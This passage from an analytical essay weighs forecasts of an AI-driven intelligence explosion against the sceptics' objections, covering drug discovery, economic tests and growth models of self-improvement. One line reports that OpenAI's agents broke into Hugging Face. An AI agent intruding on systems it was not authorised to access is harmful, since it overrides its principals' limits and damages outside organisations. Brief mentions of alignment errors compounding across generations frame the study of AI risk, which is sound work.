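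He gives several reasons for this. A small number of people make most of the discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that discovery depends on skill rather than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Successful projects often began on a small budget or as an afterthought. And since most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once.

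If progress ran ten times faster, 50 to 100 years of it would fit into 5 to 10, a period he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects it to bring prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years, though he admits that nobody may be able to confirm the lifespan within the decade. He leaves out copying a human mind into software, which he thinks is possible in principle but too hard for that period.

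He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years in ten. Both need the same average speed, so his objection is about delay. Some experiments take a fixed time and need a fixed number of repeats, however clever the experimenters are. If the unavoidable waiting comes to four years, the progress that depends on them can't happen in one year, but an enormous amount of parallel work can still finish in ten.

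The weakest part of his argument is his claim that everything else in medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. If the rest follows slowly, faster discovery helps much less. Suppose discovery takes half the time needed for medical progress, and testing and adoption take the other half. By Amdahl's law, making discovery ten times faster would then make the whole process only about 1.8 times faster. To make the whole process ten times faster, testing and adoption would have to go about ten times faster too.

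### What AI has done for medicine so far

AI has already transformed some of the early work. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, a job that could take a laboratory months or years. By 2022 its makers had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and two of them shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers now use AI to design new proteins as well. In January 2025 a team that included David Baker, the prize's third winner, reported in Nature that proteins it had designed by computer protected mice against lethal snake toxins. Later that year the company Chai Discovery reported that about one in six of the antibodies its model designed from scratch stuck to the intended target. Earlier methods had usually needed thousands of attempts.

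A drug then has to pass through trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the most advanced drugs whose target and molecule both came from AI. AI cut the time from target to candidate to about eighteen months, and the company chose the candidate in 2021. Safety studies and a small trial took the next four years. In June 2025 Nature Medicine published the results of that trial, a twelve-week phase 2a study of 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than twenty people, and a full phase 3 trial still lay ahead.

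Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, has gone further, and the Japanese drug company Takeda reported success in phase 3 trials in December 2025. Other candidates have failed, as drug candidates often do. In May 2025 Recursion, another company built around AI, dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

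In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed how drugs discovered with AI had done in clinical trials. Between 80 and 90 per cent had passed phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40 per cent had passed phase 2, which is close to the usual rate, though the number of drugs was small. AI seems to help chemists make molecules that are safe to take. It has not yet been shown to be better at picking which biological target to attack, which is where most drugs fail.

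These systems were much narrower than the AI Amodei has in mind, so their record doesn't refute him. The length of trials is a bigger problem for his dates. In an industry count for the decade to 2020, drugs took about ten years on average to get from the first human trial to American approval, and fewer than one in ten that entered trials were approved. If discovery and laboratory work take another five years and AI cuts them to one, the total falls from fifteen years to eleven. If trials still take ten years, a drug approved in 2036 would be entering them about now.

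Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because the drugs barely work. The statistics support him, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He thinks a very good drug could get through the whole process in about a year, and points out that the Covid vaccines took nine months. But Covid was a favourable case, because the virus was spreading so fast that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers produced a clear result within months, and governments had paid for factories in advance. The first American authorisation, in December 2020, was for emergency use, and full approval came the following August. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to wait for the people on placebo to decline, unless researchers find an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts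 it.

AI could therefore increase the number of good drugs in development long before it shortened the time each one takes. If ten times as many strong candidates entered trials at once, many more cures would eventually follow, provided there were enough patients and hospitals to test them. Those cures would arrive after one trial period, and whether that period lasts one year or ten matters more to Amodei's date than how intelligent the AI is.

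Even at the discovery stage, AI's contribution is hard to measure. A research group might work on a problem for years, then give its findings to a model that makes the connection completing the discovery. That connection may be useful, and it is the kind of help Amodei expects, but nobody can calculate how much it sped up the discovery without knowing how close the group already was.

### Forecasters with something to sell

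Altman, Amodei and Clark help run companies whose value depends partly on forecasts like these. Wiblin estimates that the data centres the industry is building in 2026 will need to bring in about $600 billion a year to repay investors. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in November. Amodei admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits, and says this is partly why he has kept fairly quiet about them.

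The same people have also asked for limits on their own industry, which is harder to explain as salesmanship. Clark worries that small errors in aligning AI with human intentions would add up as systems build their successors. A method that works 99.9 per cent of the time in each generation would work about 95 per cent of the time after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, citing self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack, and argued that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed and promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI.

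Amodei went further in a second essay at the end of November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. That alone would limit the loop to between four and six turns a year. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Parekh's (2026) *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. A limit that binds every company does the leaders little harm, and Amodei himself says pacing need not sacrifice their commercial advantage.

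Some people outside the companies take the prospect just as seriously. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that sells no AI models, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, not just one or two. If governments agreed with him, the dates in the table would slip by years, even if AI could do everything Clark expects of it.

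## The case that it is distant or will not come

Lifland wants governments to slow AI down because he expects the loop to work. Sceptics expect the loop to slow down by itself or never get going, for several independent reasons. Some think research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, or that a few steps nobody can speed up will hold up the rest. Economists have looked for early signs of a singularity in prices and productivity and have mostly not found them. Several AI researchers think language models lack something that more of the same training won't supply, and others point out that even the best inventions take decades to spread.

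### Growth that has to keep accelerating

The most careful attack on the growth assumption is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), by the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the hypothesis's further assumption that intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until machines are far beyond people.

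A thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent growth a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Many believers in a singularity expect even faster growth. In a model by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level before month 18 and then becomes infinite.

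Curves like that have misled people before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of the form 1/(T − t) to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Their paper's title gave the date as Friday 13 November. A little over 8 billion people were alive on that day, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows the population levelling off near 11 billion by 2100.

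He sets this against a well-known defence of the singularity by another philosopher, David Chalmers. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), Chalmers writes AI for a machine as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
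2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualifies each premise because a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban could stop capable systems from building their successors.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine which people will one day be able to emulate, though how soon depends on brain science. Thorstad does not dispute this premise, and it looks stronger now than it did in 2010, when Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Thorstad also largely accepts the second premise, since he agrees that research could take AI a little beyond present knowledge.

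Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a disputed claim he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A small shortfall from proportionality is enough to end the explosion. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 50th machine is 117 times as intelligent as the first designer. If each gain is instead only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), intelligence never reaches three times the starting level, however many generations follow.

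As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers argues that Alan Turing had only modestly more design ability than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

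Thorstad is right that one example isn't enough to support the premise. But Chalmers needs less growth than Thorstad sometimes implies. A thousandfold gain within fifty years requires only a doubling every five years. According to the notes to a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad thinks defenders retreat to weaker versions when challenged. Chalmers, however, included the weaker version from the beginning.

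Thorstad argues that research yields diminishing returns because the easiest discoveries are made first, just as the slow fish near the surface of a pond are caught first. Adjusted for inflation, drug companies won more than forty American approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because the industry spent far more money and labour on it.

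The chip example also supports the case for a singularity. Growth continued for more than forty years while ideas got harder to find, because the supply of researchers grew faster than the difficulty. AI could supply researchers far more quickly than universities can, since a trained system can be copied. Thorstad answers that good ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a vastly larger number of researchers could sustain growth for long enough to bring a singularity, a question economists have tried to answer with formal models.

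His argument about measurement is less convincing. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. But in chess and Go, the performance scale is logarithmic. A gain of 400 points in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Thorstad has a better point when he asks what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times in fifty years, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

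The best new evidence weakens his case. METR, which created the time-horizon measure, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

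Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the findings suggest that very little time is left, but he concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress has not changed.

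Even so, it has become hard to defend the kind of scepticism in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which found "exactly zero instances" on record of the process Good described. People still direct the research at Anthropic, so Good's self-running loop remains unobserved, but a milder form of the feedback probably exists. METR's year, like Turing's computer, is a single observation on a long curve, so it can't refute Thorstad's claim, which concerns many cycles of improvement.

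The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it took more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### The slowest part of the job

Under Amdahl's law, a job can go at most ten times faster if a tenth of it can't be sped up. The law also applies to AI self-improvement. Thorstad, taking this weak-link argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, argues that any process in the self-improvement loop that resists speeding up may delay the whole loop.

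How much the work that AI cannot do would slow a job depends on its share of the total. If AI did 90 per cent of the job almost instantly, the job would go about ten times faster. At 99 per cent it would go about 100 times faster, which most people would call an explosion. Each further tenfold gain would require automating nine-tenths of what was left. The argument therefore puts a low ceiling on progress only if a sizeable share of the work can never be automated. In AI research, that share might include judging which ideas deserve a large training run, and the run itself.

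Anthropic's own figures fit the pattern. In informal polls, staff with access to the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's progress only about doubled. If AI made half of the company's research work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go 1.8 times faster, which is close to METR's estimate. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the match may be luck. But the calculation shows how staff can feel far more productive while the company speeds up much less.

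In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tried out the argument in a simulation where artificial agents looked for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but their tests took just as long. An agent that chose perfectly finished in about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, and in about 900 when each took a hundred. Luuk assumed the fixed testing time, so the simulation shows what follows from that assumption but gives no evidence for it. Amodei expects clever machines to invent faster tests. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work, and most AI research is digital.

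### Signs of a singularity in the economy

In a 2015 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics would look like if a singularity were coming. He modelled an economy that combines information, which keeps getting cheaper, with conventional inputs such as labour and buildings. If information can easily replace the other inputs, growth accelerates without limit. If it can't, those inputs hold growth back, and spending shifts towards whatever computers don't make cheaper.

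Nordhaus then looked for the signs that the first case would produce. *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (C C, 2018), a forum post about the work, explains that the simplest sign would be automation replacing workers ever faster, which would raise output per worker. But productivity growth had been poor for years, and unemployment had not risen systematically. Only two of Nordhaus's seven tests pointed towards a singularity, and the trends behind those two put it roughly a century away.

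American productivity growth has picked up since 2023 but is still well within its historical range. Believers in a singularity predict much faster growth. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 and criticised in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, output grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and by an average of 100 per cent a year through 2037. Today's national accounts show no sign of such an acceleration.

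Good's mechanism could run for some time inside a few companies without showing up clearly in national productivity figures, because those companies employ a tiny share of the workforce. Doubling research speed at Anthropic, for example, would hardly change those figures. Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that computers have not been pushing the whole economy towards a singularity, but they are weak evidence about what is happening inside one laboratory.

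A related complaint is that progress outside computing has slowed. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, deBoer argues that people now live on advances their great-grandparents made. In 1900 about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. By 1970 the figure was about 20, and it is now a little under 6. Infant mortality can't fall below zero, so its decline was bound to slow. deBoer's warning against extending computing trends to everything else is fair, but it has less bearing on whether machines that could do research themselves would speed up progress in other fields.

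In October 2026 the Australian economist John Quiggin reprinted his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, originally posted on the blog Crooked Timber as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), under the title *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). Quiggin joked in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He reprinted the review because he realised it had already sketched the analysis needed by economists arguing about AI and growth, and he directed readers to the part on Moore's law and demand elasticity.

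Quiggin began from the one trend of Kurzweil's that he took seriously, a doubling of computing power every two years or so, which means a thousandfold gain in twenty. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things, very fast and for almost nothing. Their contribution to growth would then fade towards zero, much as cheaper salt does little for the economy however far its price falls. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had with music and photography, and each would then grow at computing's pace. He said that communications went from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent once it became digital. (His own example, from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in fifteen years, comes to about 50 per cent a year, which is still extraordinary.)

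Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how much more of it people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price halves and people buy exactly twice as much, the elasticity is 1 and spending stays the same. If they buy more than twice as much, computing takes a growing share of the economy.

| Elasticity of demand | Quantity bought when the price halves | Spending after a thousandfold fall in price |
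|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 times as much | a quarter of what it was |
| 1.0 | twice as much | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as much | four times what it was |

A slight difference in elasticity leads to opposite futures. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth could continue steadily at about 3 per cent, as it had for decades, only if the elasticity stayed very close to 1. He thought there might be a reason it would. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power, and if most problems turn out to be like that, cheaper computing brings only modest gains. In 2005 he put the elasticity slightly above 1 and did not rule out explosive growth.

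The reply to Quiggin is that elasticity changes with what computers can do. Nobody would have paid for a machine that wrote bad code, even a cheap one, but firms now spend heavily on machines that write good code. The revenue Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach this year suggests an elasticity well above 1 so far. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (late November 2026), Quiggin found it a little more plausible that AI would transform coding and mathematics and leave many other fields largely alone. He pointed to a chart showing that spending on AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, had flattened. One flat stretch is weak evidence, and he said that no one could tell for sure. If it lasts, the money for ever larger training runs will run out, which would slow the loop even if AI were able to improve itself.

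### What today's AI may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI differently. He thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence because they learn from text and have no working model of the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet a child learns to clear a table, which is hard for robots.

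LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one word after another. If each word has a 0.1 per cent chance of sending the answer off course, a thousand-word answer stays on course 37 per cent of the time, and a ten-thousand-word answer almost never does. This argument is much weaker now, because it assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back, which newer models do constantly. In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel marvels that AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. No system could work for that long if its errors accumulated uncorrected.

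His point about the physical world has held up better, but it applies mostly to AGI and robots, since a system could do AI research without learning to clear a table.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long said that language models imitate reasoning without doing it dependably. In 2025, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, he criticized METR's time horizons. He praised the care that went into the tests but thought the premise was wrong, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. For example, counting the letters in a word takes a person a second, but models still got it wrong when he wrote. The 50 per cent success threshold is also low for work such as accounting, which has to be right far more often.

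METR also publishes time horizons for 80 per cent success, which are much shorter but have risen at a similar speed, so the low success threshold doesn't explain the trend. Marcus's doubt about reliability still matters for anyone who wants to run these systems without human oversight. The mathematical results since he wrote have made it much harder to say that these systems can't reason, but they are weak evidence of whether a company could trust one to handle its accounts unsupervised.

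In *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects in 2025, AI researcher Nathan Lambert explained why he did not believe *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI research speeds up a hundredfold or more. He argues that companies target each new benchmark and buy training data that looks almost identical to it, so a sharp rise in scores over eighteen months reflects that effort as well as ability. He also describes research as messy. His team once found by luck that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved a model's mathematics, which a search for higher scores would not have led them to.

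Lambert infers what AI companies really expect from how they use their chips. Meta had about 400,000 and used 16,000 of them, or 4 per cent, to train Llama 3. He reasoned that if extra research computing brought explosive gains, companies would not use so much of their computing to serve customers. This is only weak evidence, because companies also need revenue from customers to pay for the chips.

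He predicted that AI would make a great deal of progress without an obvious acceleration, and that people and AI would do the research together. METR's findings count against the first prediction and support the second. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

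In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon do all the work of AI research, but doubts that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. He argues that nobody gets good at a task without practising it, and that AI companies have almost nothing for their models to practise on outside coding and a few similar fields. Code on the internet is an example of the work itself, but for most jobs the internet holds only advice and description, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary, without any games.

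Reed answers the obvious objections. Learning far more from each example would not help AI where there are no examples, he argues, and simulated practice fails because the automated researchers couldn't tell whether the simulation resembled the job. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people act. A system that learned on the job, as people do, would avoid much of this, but Reed doubts that researchers could choose a good way of learning without real problems to try it on.

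Patel gives the best counter-argument, which is about quantity. AI research has answers that can be checked, like mathematics, and once machines do this research they could build tens of thousands of times more training environments than companies have now. Reed would ask who checks that the environments resemble the world. The system's isolation also matters. Companies already sell their models widely and learn from how customers use them, so the sealed data centre he describes is only partly realistic, and he says wide deployment would solve the problem.

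This year's results fit Reed's view better than LeCun's or Marcus's. The most dramatic gains have come in mathematics and coding, where a checker can score the work, and METR's index is also weighted toward such tasks. A system that ran a company or an election campaign superbly without special practice would be strong evidence against his view. Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence, and he expects the world to look very different in fifty years, but he expects the route to be slower and more public than Clark forecasts.

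### How fast a technology spreads

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from history that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be very large but spread over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from changing how people work, which is slow. Factory owners had electric motors in the 1880s but gained little for about forty years, until they replaced the one big motor that had taken the steam engine's place with many small ones and redesigned their buildings around them. They argue that hospitals and courts will be even slower to change, because a mistake there can kill or imprison someone.

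Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a biography of Demis Hassabis, thinks AI is advancing extremely fast but that firms will still need a long time to reorganise around it. In an interview with Faster, Please!, he says coding has already changed and law and call centres are beginning to, but he recalls that many years ago people were promising driverless taxis everywhere.

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, reads the same history differently. He argues that a technology becomes worth adopting when it passes some threshold of usefulness, and that the productivity gains in that line of work then come quickly and are soon over. He calls these bursts "little local Singularities" and cites research on electrification. He thinks the national figures stay smooth only because different industries cross their thresholds at different times. Unlike the electric motor, a single AI system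 may cross many thresholds within a few years, and if it does, the national figures could stop being smooth.

Slow adoption matters less than it seems for the intelligence explosion itself, since only the firms that make AI have to adopt it. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has done so quickly, as one would expect of a company full of programmers with access to the newest models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for medicine, where Amodei's timetable also depends on doctors, regulators and patients moving quickly. It is weaker for harms than for benefits, because AI systems can harm organizations whether or not they choose to use them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

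## Whether AI research can feed on itself

Slow adoption is unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, but the rising difficulty of research might. Progress speeds up by itself only if each new system adds more than enough research to offset the added difficulty. Economists have an equation for this, and several have recently tried to estimate its parameters.

### The growth equation

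In the standard model, an AI system's ability A grows at a rate of k × Aʳ, where k is a constant and r sets how strongly present ability affects the rate. If r is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate, which gives exponential growth. If r is above 1, doubling the ability more than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

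Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After t years, A equals (1 + t/5)⁵ when r is 0.8, eᵗ when r is 1, and 1/(1 − t/5)⁵ when r is 1.2.

| Ability after | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r at 1.2, the formula divides by zero at year five, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With r at 0.8 there is no singularity, but ability still rises 32-fold in five years, while its annual growth slows from about 150 per cent in the first year to about 70 per cent in the fifth. After one year, ability in the fastest case is less than 25 per cent higher than in the slowest, so a company would need a very accurate measure of ability to know which of the three cases it was in.

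In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Oxford researcher Toby Ord interprets such a date as a deadline before which some factor missing from the equation must become dominant.

### Where the exponent comes from

Two factors reduce r. The economist Charles Jones included both in a 1995 model of how research produces ideas, and several recent models of AI use his formulation.

Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Jones represented this with a number λ (lambda), which is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which he represented with β (beta). If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a team of fixed size can achieve by about 29 per cent.

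With a fixed human staff, growth therefore fades. AI researchers change this, because better software also enlarges the workforce. If A measures how efficiently the AI runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The exponent then becomes r = 1 + λ − β, so an explosion requires λ to exceed β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15 per cent. Swapping the two values makes r 0.8, and each doubling then lowers the growth rate by 13 per cent.

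Most attempts at measurement estimate the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 whenever r is. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Tadepalli (2026) lists the published figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Ege Erdil and colleagues put the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden at 1.2 for computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill at 1.89 for language models. Daniel Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. The figures lean towards an explosion, but most of their ranges include values below 1. They also come from years when people did the research, so they reflect how quickly new ideas became harder for people to find.

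In this model, A stands for efficiency, and making an AI more efficient to run doesn't make it more intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, because a large enough workforce of AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter turns

The growth equation assumes that improvement is continuous and that each gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with the time between parents and children or between one infection and the next.

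If each turn takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of turns fits into any period. Each turn adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however large the gains are. A true singularity needs infinitely many turns before a fixed date, so the turns must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Turns of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years. Turns of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so ability stays finite at every date.

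Ord proves that a loop made of separate turns produces a singularity exactly when the turns take a finite total time and the gains add up without limit. The size of each gain matters surprisingly little. Ability could reach infinity even if each turn added less than the last, provided the turns shortened fast enough, but multiplying ability enormously in every turn would not produce a singularity if the turns shortened too slowly.

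Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making chips faster, and they run on those chips. Each time the chips double in speed, the systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and so on, and chip speed becomes infinite at year four.

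If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings proceed as before and finish after three years and nine months, with chips 16 times as fast as at the start. The fifth takes another three months, so at year four they are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on their speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual gain, compared with about 1.4-fold under Moore's law.

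How short a turn could get depends on what the AI is improving. Ord notes that an AI can rewrite the software scaffold around a model in seconds, while designing a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon. Governments could also set a minimum length by law, as Amodei's proposed wait would, but this would not limit the gain from each turn. At six turns a year, a company that doubled its AI's ability each turn would still improve it 64-fold in a year.

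Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would plausibly go through several phases. AI ability now grows exponentially at a pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the research, each round of improvement would take less time and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential. Ability would then level off, either because the designers reach the limits of their chips, algorithms or training data, or because the system they started from had a flaw that its successors inherited.

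Accelerating growth does not have to reach infinity in a finite time. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the pattern continued, it would eventually outpace any exponential but still be finite on every date. Ord notes that Kurzweil's double exponential growth is of the same general kind.

Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time an AI works on one kind of task before making a mistake becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on that task, even if it is no better at anything else. Ord applies the same warning to METR's time horizons.

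Ord's mathematics constrains the shape of the curve but not its height. If ability rose a thousandfold within a few years and then levelled off, people could hardly foresee or steer what followed, and the result would count as a technological singularity in the sense used here. Ord also points out that AI that only made research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

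### Whether chips hold the loop back

AI research needs experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need computers. A company that automated its researchers would have vastly more thinking to apply to about the same number of chips. How much faster its research went would depend on how far clever planning could replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers can replace chips. If it is above 1, a company with enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and chips and researchers start out equally important. A company with infinitely many researchers and the same chips would then get only twice as much effective research as before.

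In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that the conditions for an explosion depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, an explosion requires only that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of research. If it is below 1, an explosion happens only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this second condition is fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI.

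They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. The companies appear to have replaced researchers with computing, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, well above 1.

The alternative is to count experiments instead of computing. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so the useful experiments may be those close to the size of the latest model. Models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it. Counting experiments gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin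 of error includes zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Later estimates differ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, cites one in which OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the estimates from both versions could be badly off.

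A company can also loosen this limit by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict how a large model will behave from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at making such predictions. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the answer may matter as much as the number of chips.

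### How many researchers can work at once

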